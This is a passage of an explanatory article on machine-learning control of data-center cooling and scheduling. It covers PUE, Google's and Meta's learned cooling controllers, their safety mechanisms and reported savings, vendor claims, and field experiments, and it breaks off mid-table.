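# Machine-learning control of data-center cooling, scheduling and capacity

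## How data centers are cooled and their work assigned

A data center is a building that houses servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. In machine-learning control, software that has learned from measurements makes some of the data center's operating choices, such as how cold to make the cooling water, which machine should run a program, and how much processor time or electrical power a program may use. Engineers have traditionally made these choices in advance, with fixed settings and written rules. A learned system's authority, meaning how much it may change without a person's approval, ranges from none to direct control of fans and valves.

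### From the server to the outside air

Nearly all the power a server draws turns into heat. According to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*, a cooling system has to capture that heat, carry it away and release it outdoors. In an air-cooled hall, the server racks stand in parallel rows. Servers draw cool air from the cold aisle in front of them and blow it out into the hot aisle behind. According to Van Geet and Sickinger's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (2024), the air warms by anywhere from 10°F to more than 40°F (about 6 to 22°C) as it passes through a server. Curtains or solid panels keep the hot and cold air from mixing.

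Air handlers take in the hot air. Each has a fan and a coil of pipe carrying cold water. The air gives up its heat to the water and returns to the cold aisle. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, lists two things a controller can adjust at this stage: the fan speed, which sets the airflow, and the valve opening, which sets how much water passes through the coil. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a fan at 80 percent of full speed draws about half its full power.

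The warmed water travels to a central plant, where a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves heat from the chilled-water loop into a separate loop of condenser water. Pumps carry the condenser water to outdoor cooling towers, where fans blow air through it. A little of the water evaporates, and the rest returns cooler. Operators can change the temperature of the chilled water, the speed of the pumps, the number of chillers running and the speed of the tower fans, which sets the temperature of the returning condenser water. In mild weather, the towers can provide some or all of the cooling without the chillers, which engineers call free cooling. Van Geet and Sickinger note that many data centers in cool climates have no chillers.

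A change at one end of this chain spreads to the other. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes this sequence in a large building. When the air leaving a coil gets too warm, the valve opens to let more chilled water through. The water takes on more heat, so the chiller works harder to hold it at its set temperature and puts more heat into the condenser loop. The tower fan then speeds up. At some load the running chillers can no longer keep up, and another one has to start.

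Racks full of AI processors are starting to produce too much heat for air cooling. Liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air, so newer halls run coolant through metal plates on the chips, and a distribution unit transfers the heat from that coolant to the building's water. The coolant's temperature and flow can then be adjusted along with the other cooling settings. The outdoor equipment may stay much the same.

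ASHRAE recommends that air enter servers at 18 to 27°C. It also publishes wider allowable ranges, such as 15 to 32°C for one common class of equipment. Manufacturers have tested that the equipment works within these ranges, but the tests don't assure its reliability. Van Geet and Sickinger suggest aiming for 25 to 26°C, slightly below the recommended maximum, to leave room for error. A controller's operating envelope is the range of settings and conditions within which operators let it act.

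### Conventional control

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers form the lowest level of the control system. Each compares one measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts a device to reduce the difference. For example, if the air leaving a coil should be at 20°C but is at 22°C, the controller opens the water valve. It opens the valve further if the error persists, and opens it less if the temperature is already dropping fast.

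Supervisory control, the layer above these loops, chooses which machines run and the setpoints that the loops maintain. In most plants this layer is a set of hand-written rules called a sequence of operations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane, explains that the sequence governs when each piece of equipment turns on or off and what setpoint it receives. One rule might start a second chiller once the first has run near full capacity for fifteen minutes. The rules and the loops are both part of the local control system, the building's own automation.

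This arrangement wastes energy partly because the loops work independently. In the hall that Lazic and colleagues studied, every air handler had its own PID controller, and the group could settle into a state where some units did very little while others ran at full capacity to compensate. Another layer of software had to rebalance them using rules of thumb. By the cube law, two identical fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, using a quarter of the power. Van Geet and Sickinger describe neighboring units working against each other, one humidifying the air while the other dries it.

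Cautious cooling settings also use extra energy. People choose the setpoint that a PID controller maintains, and they leave a safety margin. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) points out that the controller cannot take in an optimization objective such as lower energy use. Data Center Frontier describes older halls that operators keep too cold because of a few local hot spots, and plants that make their water colder than necessary.

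Running the tower fans harder uses more fan power but gives the chiller cooler condenser water, so the chiller draws less. The balance that uses the least power overall shifts with outdoor temperature and humidity and with the heat from the servers. The equipment also changes as it ages. Luo and colleagues argue that engineers can hardly write rules that come close to the optimum in all conditions, because there are so many possible combinations of setpoints and so many outside influences on the best one.

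Saving this energy does not necessarily require a learned controller. Much of ASHRAE's chapter covers how to reset setpoints and sequence equipment for efficiency, and it lists proper tuning of existing control loops as one way to reduce energy use. When savings are measured against a badly tuned plant, a good engineer could have achieved part of them without machine learning.

### Power usage effectiveness

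Operators measure a facility's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole facility uses in a year divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Suppose a site uses 152 gigawatt-hours in a year, of which the servers use 100 and cooling uses 40. Its PUE is 1.52. If a new controller cuts cooling energy by 10 percent, the site saves 4 gigawatt-hours. Its PUE falls to 1.48, and its total electricity use falls by about 2.6 percent.

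*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an industry average PUE of 1.52, based on 644 responses to the Uptime Institute's annual survey of operators. The average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 and has changed slowly since, because operators made the cheap improvements first. Large sites do better, and *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports an average of 1.36 when sites are weighted by size. A controller can save little energy at the best sites, because at a PUE of 1.1, cooling, electrical losses and everything else besides computing use only about 9 percent of the site's energy.

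PUE can also overstate the benefit of a change. The fans inside servers count as computing equipment, and they speed up when the incoming air gets warmer. In Van Geet and Sickinger's example, raising a server's inlet air from 77°F to 91°F (25 to 33°C) makes its fans turn 30 percent faster and draw more than twice the power. That extra power goes into the denominator, so PUE may improve by more than the site's actual consumption does. They add that the cooling plant usually saves much more power than the server fans add.

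### How a scheduler assigns work

Where heat arises in a data center depends on which machines are busy, and a cluster scheduler controls that by assigning work to them. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's scheduler, Borg, after more than a decade of use, when it typically managed machines in groups of about 10,000.

A Borg user submits a job, which is one or more tasks that run the same program, and states how much processor time, memory and disk space each task needs. Borg checks the request against the user's quota, an allowance of resources at a given priority, and rejects the job at once if the quota is too small. Otherwise the tasks join a queue, which the scheduler scans from high priority to low. For each task, the scheduler finds the machines with enough room, counting resources used by lower-priority tasks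 as free. It then scores those machines and picks one. It gives higher scores, for example, to machines that already have the program's files and to those that would spread the job's tasks across different power supplies, so that one failure does not stop them all. The median task started about 25 seconds after submission.

Each task has a limit on how much of a resource it may use. A task that exceeds its processor limit usually just slows down, because the machine can withhold the excess from one moment to the next. Memory is harder to take back, so a task that exceeds its memory limit is usually killed. Even when tasks stay within their limits, Borg may kill them to make room for a more important task. It kills lower-priority tasks on the machine, starting with the lowest, and puts them back in the queue. Tasks can be set up to receive a warning so that they have time to save their work,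 but in practice the warning reached them only about 80 percent of the time. Production tasks cannot evict one another, which prevents most chains of evictions.

Choosing machines well is difficult because a machine can run out of one resource while others are still free. If a machine has 64 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory, four programs that each ask for 16 cores and 32 gigabytes fill all of its cores but only half of its memory. The other 128 gigabytes are stranded, meaning that they are free but no program can use them without a core to run on. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much capacity is stranded in Microsoft's Azure cloud, using two weeks of records from more than a million virtual machines (the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent). The calculation added virtual machines of the usual proportions to each server until a resource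 ran out. On average, 8 percent of processor capacity was stranded, 18 percent of memory, 29 percent of network capacity and 54 percent of solid-state storage.

Borg at first spread its tasks widely, which left slack on every machine for sudden surges but left few machines empty enough for a large task. Packing machines as tightly as possible leaves little slack, so any error in estimating a program's needs harms other programs on the same machine. Google settled on a scoring method that combines the two approaches and is meant to reduce stranded resources. It packed machines about 3 to 5 percent better than tight packing did.

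Much reserved capacity also sits idle. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025), a study of the German software company's own cloud, found that users request far more processor capacity than they use, while their memory requests are closer to what they use. Operators respond with overcommitment, which means promising more capacity than a machine has because they predict that users will not all need their full share at once. For example, a machine with 64 cores might host ten virtual machines of 8 cores each, for a total of 80 cores. If each uses 4 cores on average, the machine has capacity to spare. But if nine become fully busy at once, they need 72 cores and slow each other down.

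How much an operator can overcommit depends on the forecast. Reidys and colleagues give the example of a virtual machine that uses up to 75 percent of its allocation in its busiest period of the day, but only 30 and 55 percent in the other two. A scheduler given only the daily peak has to keep 75 percent available around the clock. A scheduler that can predict the pattern can lend out a further 45 percentage points in the first quieter period and 20 in the second. However, relieving a shortage of one resource exposes a shortage of another. In their calculation for Azure, overcommitting processors alone cut the share of time in which processors were the bottleneck from 69 to 33 percent, but raised the share for memory from 29 to 49 percent.

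### Reinforcement learning and model-predictive control

In reinforcement learning (RL), software takes actions, receives a score called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring a high total reward over time. In the cooling plants studied by Luo and colleagues, the software read the sensors every five minutes and chose setpoints and on/off commands. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. RL normally requires trial and error, and in a data center a bad action may overheat a row of servers.

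Offline RL learns without trials, using only records of what the sensors showed, what the old controller did and what happened next. Because the records include only the old controller's choices, the software has to extrapolate to predict the effects of settings that nobody has tried. Lazic and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they wanted to learn a model of their hall. They had plenty of data from the PID controllers, but those controllers had held conditions so steady that the data contained too little information about the effects of other settings.

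Model-predictive control (MPC) plans ahead with a model of the plant. At every step, it predicts how temperatures would change under different sequences of settings, selects the sequence that best meets its objective, and applies only the first settings in that sequence. It then measures again and makes a new plan, so fresh measurements keep correcting the model's errors. The controller of Lazic and colleagues did this every 30 seconds.

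The labels "reinforcement learning" (RL) and "model predictive control" (MPC) overlap. The controller in the Google hall used MPC with a simple model that it had learned from a few hours of data, and Lazic and colleagues also call it RL. This contradicts one of Luo and colleagues' reasons for preferring RL, that MPC requires a detailed physical model that someone must develop and maintain for each building.

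Under either method, operators can impose two kinds of limits. An action constraint applies to the command, for example that the chilled-water setpoint must stay between 7 and 13°C. Software can always enforce this by rejecting values outside the range. An observation constraint applies to the plant's response, for example that no cold aisle may exceed 27°C. A controller can meet this limit only as reliably as it can predict that response, and Luo and colleagues write that they found it impossible to guarantee compliance.

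Few published methods have been tested against this difficulty outside simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) used the abstracts of 28 control studies to classify them by where testing took place. Eighteen used simulation alone, and five ran tests on physical hardware or in a working facility.

### Forms of authority

A learned system has the least authority when it only recommends settings, which an operator then enters or ignores. Google's cooling software worked this way until 2018, when it began to control the plant directly.

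A system with real control more often sends setpoints for the PID loops to reach than drives the machinery itself. Its commands then reach the equipment through the local control system. At the sites in Luo and colleagues' study, the local system checked each command for safety, could modify it before passing it on, and could return to its own conventional rules, called the fallback controller. Lazic and colleagues' software replaced the PID loops and set fan speeds and valve openings itself.

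A scheduling system may use machine learning only to make forecasts. Reidys and colleagues' system, Coach, predicts what times of day each virtual machine will be busy, and a separate scheduling policy uses the prediction to choose a server. A forecast that is too low will crowd busy virtual machines onto one server, as a bad command would.

An AI system can also write a rule that people then read, test and install, as happened with one of Borg's scoring rules. Once installed, the rule is ordinary code that runs without a model. It may be used across an entire fleet, but the AI that wrote it has no authority over that fleet. Engineers can check the rule for faults before it affects any jobs. They cannot do the same for a model that chooses settings while the plant runs, especially one that is retrained every day, because its future choices do not exist yet.

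"Autonomous" is too loose a word for comparing such systems. The useful questions are more specific:

- Which variables can the system change? Adjusting a water temperature is a lesser power than switching off a chiller.
- Within what range? A system that may move a setpoint by one degree can neither save much nor break much.
- How often does it act? Nobody can approve a command every 30 seconds, whereas one a day is easy to review.
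- How much of the fleet does it cover? The same error is a local nuisance in one hall and an outage if it strikes everywhere at once.
- Who or what checks a command before it takes effect: an operator, the local control system, or nobody?
- What takes over if the system fails or someone switches it off, and does it do so before the servers overheat?

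## What operators report about learned cooling control

Google and Meta have let learned software choose settings for cooling equipment in working data centers, and their own staff wrote most of the public accounts. In 2014, Google had a model that predicted efficiency. In 2016, it had software that recommended settings, and by 2018 it had software that sent commands to the plant.

### Google's predictive model

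Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data center team, started the work as a side project. His paper *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* describes a neural network that predicted a site's PUE from 19 inputs, including the servers' power draw, the weather, several setpoints, and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers running. The data consisted of 184,435 records taken at five-minute intervals over about two years. Gao trained the network on 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest, where its predictions differed from the actual PUE by 0.004 on average.

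Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, presented this result as 99.6 percent accuracy. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because at a PUE of 1.1 an error of 0.004 is about 4 percent of the overhead, the only part that better cooling can reduce. Gao also shuffled the records before splitting them into training and test sets, so a typical test record came from within minutes of a training record, which made the test easier than predicting a new season.

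Engineers used the model only to predict the effect of changing one input at a time. For example, it predicted that PUE would fall by about 0.005 if the cooling water ran 3°F (1.7°C) warmer. Operators tried this for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half of earlier operation under similar server load and weather. PUE fell by about the predicted amount when the cooling towers worked alone, but it did not fall when the chillers were also running, because the towers were already at full capacity.

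Staff also used the model when electrical work forced them to move about 40 percent of one site's server traffic elsewhere for several days. They combined its simulations with their knowledge of the plant to choose new cooling settings, which lowered PUE by about 0.02. The model also helped them catch errors. At some sites, actual PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 higher than predicted, and the local teams traced the difference to gas meters that reported in inconsistent units.

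Gao warned that accuracy may drop in conditions with few records, and errors did grow above a PUE of 1.14, where data were scarce. This matters more when a model controls the cooling than when it only recommends settings, because a controller optimizing for savings will try combinations of settings that the old rules rarely used.

### From recommendations to direct control

By 2016 Gao was working with DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought in 2014. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described three groups of neural networks. One predicted future PUE, which the software used to find efficient settings. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could avoid recommending settings that would exceed the plant's operating limits.

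Evans and Gao tested the system at one live data center and reported that it cut cooling energy by 40 percent. Their graph of a typical test day shows PUE dropping when operators turned the recommendations on and jumping back when they turned them off. This comparison is fairly strong because the equipment stays the same and the weather changes little within hours. However, Google picked the day, and Evans and Gao did not report how many days the test lasted. They described the saving both as "up to 40 percent" and as a consistent 40 percent.

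The 40 percent cut applied to cooling alone and amounted to a 15 percent cut in the site's overhead, which also includes electrical losses. Google's fleet averaged a PUE of 1.12 in 2013. At a site with that PUE, cutting the overhead by 15 percent would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6 percent of the site's electricity. VentureBeat later reported a 15 percent reduction in PUE itself, which would have taken such a site to 0.95, but PUE cannot fall below 1. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Jonathan Koomey, a data center energy specialist, put cooling at around 10 percent of a center's consumption. He thought applying machine learning to the computing load offered ten times as much potential.

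*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked for a way to get the savings without the manual work. Google announced direct control in August 2018, after about nine months of operation. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, told VentureBeat that automation allowed finer adjustments, made more often and with fewer mistakes.

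Google removed the approval step because it was slow and laborious. Joe Kava, Google's vice president of data centers, said that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving AI more control. Figures on how often operators had rejected a recommendation, and whether they had been right to, could have supported that trust, but Gamble and Gao give none.

### One control cycle

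Every five minutes, the software takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors and sends it to neural networks running in Google's cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. From billions of possible combinations, the software discards those in which it has low confidence and those that would break limits set by the operators, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

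The chosen settings are sent back to the data center as instructions. The local control system checks them against its own limits and, if they pass, applies them to the equipment. Five minutes later the cycle starts again with new measurements.

No one approves individual commands, but a manager can watch the system, see its confidence in its planned changes, and intervene. Gamble and Gao do not list the variables it can change or the range allowed for each, though MIT Technology Review mentions fans, ventilation and other equipment. Fuenffinger says operators were surprised when, for example, the software learned to make the water colder than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the building.

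### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao name eight safeguards but describe four of them (constant communication, continuous monitoring, automatic failover and smooth transfer) in only a phrase each, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

| Mechanism | What it does | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the model has low confidence | The model guesses about conditions it has rarely seen |
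| Two-layer verification | Checks commands against operators' limits in the cloud, then against local limits on site | A model error or software fault produces a forbidden command |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact | A broken connection leaves the plant running on old commands |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits during AI control | A permitted command turns out to have a harmful effect |
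| Automatic failover | Puts the system into a neutral state when it breaks a limit | Nobody reacts in time to a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | The switch itself jolts pumps, fans or temperatures |
| Backup rules | Run the plant conventionally when AI control ends | The plant has no working controller |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time and overrule its actions | People notice a problem that the software has missed |

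The two checks on commands are the strongest protection because they enforce action constraints. Monitoring and failover act only after the plant has broken an observation constraint, such as a temperature limit, so they protect the servers only if the backup rules restore cooling before the heat does damage. Gamble and Gao do not report how long a failover takes.

Uncertainty estimation relies on a model's estimate of its own confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong. None of the eight mechanisms, as Google describes them, tests whether the sensors are accurate. If a thermometer reads too low, the neural networks, the monitoring software and the backup rules could all act on the same false temperature. An operator might notice the error, but only by checking another source.

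### Google's results under direct control

Google narrowed the operating limits when it let the software act without approval. Gamble and Gao describe this as giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability, and they expected to widen the limits as the technology matured. They did not publish the original limits or the narrower ones.

They measured results in kilowatts per ton, the electrical power a plant uses for each ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts. A plant that improves by 30 percent might go from 0.50 to 0.35 kilowatts per ton. Because the measure divides by the heat removed, a site does not appear more efficient just because its servers are doing less. The measure does not correct for weather, though, and cooling takes less power on a cold day.

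The controller was 12 percent better than the site's historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period in their graph.

The graph does not establish that the controller's learning caused the improvement. Its trailing twelve-month average begins in September 2017, around the time direct control started. If the early averages included months before the launch, the average would have improved as those months dropped out, even if the controller had learned nothing. Seasonal weather could also have affected the trend until the software had run for a full year.

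"Before AI control" could mean before the recommendation system or only before direct control. If it means before the recommendation system, part of the 30 percent may come from practices that operators had already learned and adopted. Comparing the 30 percent with the 40 percent from 2016 also cannot show how much the narrower envelope reduced savings, because the two figures use different measures. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

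### Meta's airflow controller

Meta gave its software a narrower task and has described it more precisely. Most of its existing data centers use outdoor air for cooling. Air enters on the upper floor, where the plant can warm it with server exhaust or cool and humidify it with a water mist. A wall of supply fans then pushes it down to the servers. The local control system, called the building management system, has separate control loops for temperature, humidity and airflow.

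The learned policy is a neural network that uses sensor readings to choose the airflow setpoint, which determines how fast the supply fans run. According to Meta, the limits on temperature (65 to 85°F, or 18 to 30°C) and relative humidity (13 to 80 percent) stay fixed. The policy can therefore save energy only by keeping the halls within those limits with less air. Using less air also saves water in hot or dry weather, when the plant has to mist the incoming air.

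Meta considered it too risky to train the policy on a live plant, so it used a physics simulator. Training starts from a recorded state of a data center. The software tries different airflow settings, and the simulator predicts the state and reward that would follow each one. The settings with the best rewards become new training examples for the policy. Simulation lets Meta train the policy on weather and server loads that its records do not contain, and prepare a policy for a newly opened building.

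The approach works only if the simulator is accurate. Meta checked it on 24 random dates in 2021 and found an average error of 1.3°F (0.7°C) in the temperature of the air supplied to the servers. Meta also simulated 15 days around a severe Texas winter storm, when the outdoor temperature fell to -2°F (-19°C). The average error was 0.5°F (0.3°C), even though the simulator received only the outdoor conditions, two setpoints and the server load.

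These are good results for supply-air temperature, but the building's own controls hold it close to a setpoint, which makes it easier to predict. The policy's main risk is that too little air reaches some servers. To avoid this, Meta wants to limit how much the air warms in the cold aisle, or to keep the pressure there high enough that hot exhaust does not flow back. Meta did not publish the simulator's error for either quantity.

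The pilot began in 2021 in one data center region, where the policy directly controlled the airflow setpoint. Over a couple of years, it cut supply-fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average. Fan power varies with the cube of airflow, so about 7 percent less airflow would be enough for that energy saving. Meta reported that temperatures never left the permitted range. The 20 percent covers only the supply fans, and if the servers' own fans sped up to compensate for slightly warmer air, they offset part of the saving.

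Meta does not say who can override the policy, how often it acts, or what takes over if it fails. The building management system still operates the fans. Meta also published a week-long comparison of the policy's setpoint with the system's original one, which suggests that the old formula was still available. That formula would be an obvious fallback, but Meta does not describe it as one.

### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

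Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since expanded the method from the pilot to the air-cooled data centers in its fleet and no longer considers it an experiment. It doesn't give the number of sites, and its savings figures are still from the pilot. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers cool their processors with liquid, so a policy that controls only room airflow affects less of their cooling.

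Google's current use of learned cooling control is less clear. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports a fleet-wide PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention learned cooling control, and neither do the highlights of its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Google may still be using the system, but these sources provide no way to turn Gamble and Gao's "multiple" data centers in 2018 into a current count. Google's PUE fell from 1.12 in 2013 to 1.09 in 2025, so its overhead shrank by about a quarter relative to its computing energy. New buildings, better equipment and any learned control all contributed to that change, but the average does not show how much each contributed.

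Alibaba's *Green cloud computing* reports that an "intelligent O&M [operations and maintenance] algorithm" was running in 24 of its own data centers on March 31, 2026. These sites belong to a group with an average PUE of 1.187. Alibaba does not say which settings the algorithm changes, whether it learned them from data, or whether people approve its choices, so it could have less authority than Meta's policy or considerably more.

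Huawei describes a system closer to Google's, in which a model learns how a cooling plant's settings, server load and weather affect PUE, and an optimizer looks for the best combination of settings. Huawei's *Energy Efficiency Optimization Solution iCooling@AI* advertises PUE reductions of 8 to 15 percent. Data Centre Solutions' *How AI helps Huawei build green data centres* reports an 8 percent reduction at Huawei's own cloud site in Langfang, China, where the software sends its chosen settings to the plant's control systems.

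Those percentages are plausible only at sites with a lot of overhead. An 8 percent reduction lowers a PUE of 1.50 to 1.38 and eliminates about a quarter of the overhead. At Google's average PUE of 1.09, the same percentage would eliminate nearly all the overhead.

Microsoft and Amazon have emphasized other ways to save. Microsoft (2026) describes a data center design that uses no water for cooling during operation, because liquid circulates past the chips in a closed loop. *Flexible Cooling for AI Growth* (Bianchini, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) describes cooling liquid-cooled AI processors and air-cooled machines differently within the same Microsoft data center. Amazon uses water to cool incoming air only when the outdoor temperature exceeds about 85°F (29°C), according to WaterTech Online's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency*.

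Amazon tested warmer operation by comparing two identical data centers on the same campus, and the warmer one used about half as much water. Because the two buildings had the same weather, this is a better comparison than one with an earlier year. It also shows that a simple rule can save a lot of water. Amazon has also written control software for its own liquid-cooling equipment, but does not describe it as learned. Either company could still be using learned control somewhere in its fleet without having announced it.

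Vendors are now bringing learned control to liquid cooling. Gao left Google and co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centers. Its software adjusts the distribution units that pump coolant to racks of AI processors. During AI training, the load on thousands of processors can jump at once, and an ordinary temperature controller reacts only after the coolant has warmed. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* describes software that monitors the racks' power draw so it can change the setpoints within seconds, before the temperature rises.

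In January 2026, Phaidra reported using this software across a 100-megawatt cluster of graphics processors. Temperatures had been overshooting their target by 3 to 5°C, and the overshoot fell to less than 0.5°C. Phaidra had first trained the software in a detailed simulation of NVIDIA's computing equipment. If the result holds up, operators could run the coolant warmer because they would need a smaller margin for sudden peaks. But the figure comes from the seller and measures temperature stability, not energy use.

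Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists the cloud company CoreWeave, the data center operator AirTrunk and NVIDIA among those that have deployed its products, but doesn't specify what each one lets the software control. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a trial by the two companies, due to start in July 2026, that would predict server temperatures and adjust the cooling to match.

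### General-purpose AI agents

The systems at Google and Meta each do one task, whereas a general-purpose agent uses a large language model to work through many kinds of task, often by operating other software. Meta (2026) uses such agents to find and fix performance problems in its computing infrastructure, and it credits the program with recovering hundreds of megawatts of power. These savings come from running programs more efficiently, and Meta does not attribute them to changes in the cooling plant.

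Vendors' use of the word "agent" makes it hard to tell whether anyone has gone further. Phaidra calls its coolant controller an agent, though the controller's task is narrow. The company says its agents use reinforcement learning and large language models for separate tasks, including managing coolant units and analyzing sensor data, but does not say which technique it uses for which task. Its Prism product is an AI assistant for operators and technicians, a role that does not require control over equipment.

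Researchers have tried broader agents in simulation. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen-Perez and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is a benchmark for reinforcement learning and agentic AI in liquid cooling. None of the companies discussed here clearly describes a general-purpose agent choosing setpoints for a working plant, though Phaidra's account leaves the possibility open.

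### Automated leak response

Some of the most drastic automatic actions in a data center don't need machine learning. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described how its Mission Control software responds to leaks in liquid-cooled halls. The halls have sensing ropes above and around the racks and detection pans inside them. When a sensor detects liquid, the software may stop programs, isolate the affected servers, cut power circuits and close cooling valves.

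Mission Control chooses among these actions using a policy that the operator configures, based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. NVIDIA supplies templates for leaks at the device, rack, row, room and building levels. The software then coordinates the management chips in the servers, the program that runs the computing cluster, and the building management system.

In NVIDIA's leak response, "policy" means a written rule, whereas in Meta's system it means a trained neural network. As NVIDIA describes it, no part of the leak response is learned, so an operator can read the rule in advance and work out what it will do for any combination of location and device count. But the rule can have far more immediate consequences than Meta's network, which can only change the speed of the supply fans. A false alarm could stop expensive work across many machines, and a missed leak could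 destroy the machines.

### What the companies leave out

Companies choose which results to publish and have little reason to publicize a site where the software saved nothing or operators turned it off. The reported savings therefore come from selected sites. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little help to operators estimating savings at their own facilities. It still describes Google's 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark.

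Data Centre Magazine (2026) overstates the scope of that result. It describes a 40 percent reduction from a deployment across Google's global fleet, but Evans and Gao reported a test at one data center and a plan to use the system more widely.

There is less evidence about safety than about energy. Google and Meta both report safe operation, but neither says how often operators intervened or backup controls took over. A low number of interventions could mean either that the software worked well or that nobody was watching closely, so the number of automatic failovers would be more informative. At Google, each failover caused by a broken limit would mean either that the plant had gone out of bounds even though a command had passed both layers of checks, or that something else had gone wrong during AI control. The share of hours under AI control would show whether operators trusted the software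 during heat waves and equipment failures or mainly in easy conditions.

The number of sites and the length of operation matter because serious failures may be rare. A controller that acts every five minutes sends about 105,000 sets of commands a year. If one set in 100,000 caused servers to overheat, a site would have about one such event a year and could easily run for nine months without one.

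## Field experiments on working cooling plants

Three research teams have tested learned controllers on working plants and published enough detail to show how the software chose its settings, what it replaced and how they calculated the savings. The tests took place on a Google server floor, at two commercial facilities in a project by DeepMind, Google and Trane, and in two server rooms of a Chinese data center. Each team built its own controller, ran the test and analyzed the results.

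Field experiments on working cooling plants are still uncommon. *From Data to Valves* (2026), a paper on a self-learning building controller, reports that reinforcement learning has had only a few real deployments.

### A Google server floor

Lazic and colleagues used their controller to set the fan speed and valve opening of every air handler, many dozens in all, on one floor of a large Google data center. The goal was to keep the cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference between hot and cold aisles near their targets while using as little fan power and chilled water as possible. The pressure difference keeps cool air flowing through the servers, which reduces the load on the servers' own fans.

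The controller needed a model of how the floor responds to its settings. Lazic and colleagues used a linear one, which predicts each reading half a minute ahead as a weighted sum of recent readings and settings:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C·d[t−1]

x stands for the temperatures and pressures, u for the fan speeds and valve openings, and d for two things the controller can't affect, the servers' power draw and the temperature of the incoming water. A, B and C are tables of weights that the software learns. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses the previous two and a half minutes of data. To reduce the number of weights, Lazic and colleagues assumed that a sensor responds only to nearby air handlers, and they reused weights wherever the floor's layout repeats. The linear approximation was good enough within the narrow range where the floor operates,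 although a server floor is not really linear.

To learn the weights, the software varied every fan and valve at random for three hours. At each step it added a small random change to the current setting and limited the result to a safe range, which the team took from past operation. For example, a fan might be limited to between 40 and 80 percent of full speed and to changes of at most 5 points per step. If it is at 78 percent and the random change is +4, the software sets it to 80 percent.

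Lazic and colleagues' system learned by trial and error in a working data center, which other operators have avoided. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) lists unsafe temperatures among the risks of learning online. A reviewer of Lazic and colleagues' paper asked whether the team had monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration or had only limited the size of the steps. The published method describes limits on the commands but no separate temperature check.

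Lazic and colleagues also tested whether the random exploration was necessary. They trained one alternative model on a week of records from the old PID controllers, which was 56 times as much data. They trained another on three hours in which the software always applied the settings that its current model rated best. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day. When temperature and pressure were near their targets, the model trained on three hours of random exploration had the lowest average cost, 110 in the controller's own units. The cost was 118 for the model trained on PID records and 140 for the model trained on best-rated settings. The water was warmer on the last model's day, but the ranking was the same within each of four groups of similar water temperature and server load.

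While in control, the software uses model-predictive control and makes a new plan every 30 seconds. Each plan minimizes this score:

score = Σ q·(reading − target)² + Σ r·(setting − minimum setting)²

The weights q and r determine how much a missed target matters compared with extra fan speed or water. Strict limits apply only to the settings, each of which must stay within its range and change by no more than the permitted step. A cold aisle that is half a degree too warm raises the score as much as one that is half a degree too cold. The controller had no strict temperature limit, but it stayed near its target because missing it raised the score.

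Lazic and colleagues compared one day of the learned controller with a week of PID control at the same targets. They used only the readings close to target, about 74 percent in both cases, and sorted them by conditions. The costs in this table are again in the controller's own units.

| Incoming water | Server load | PID controllers | Learned controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
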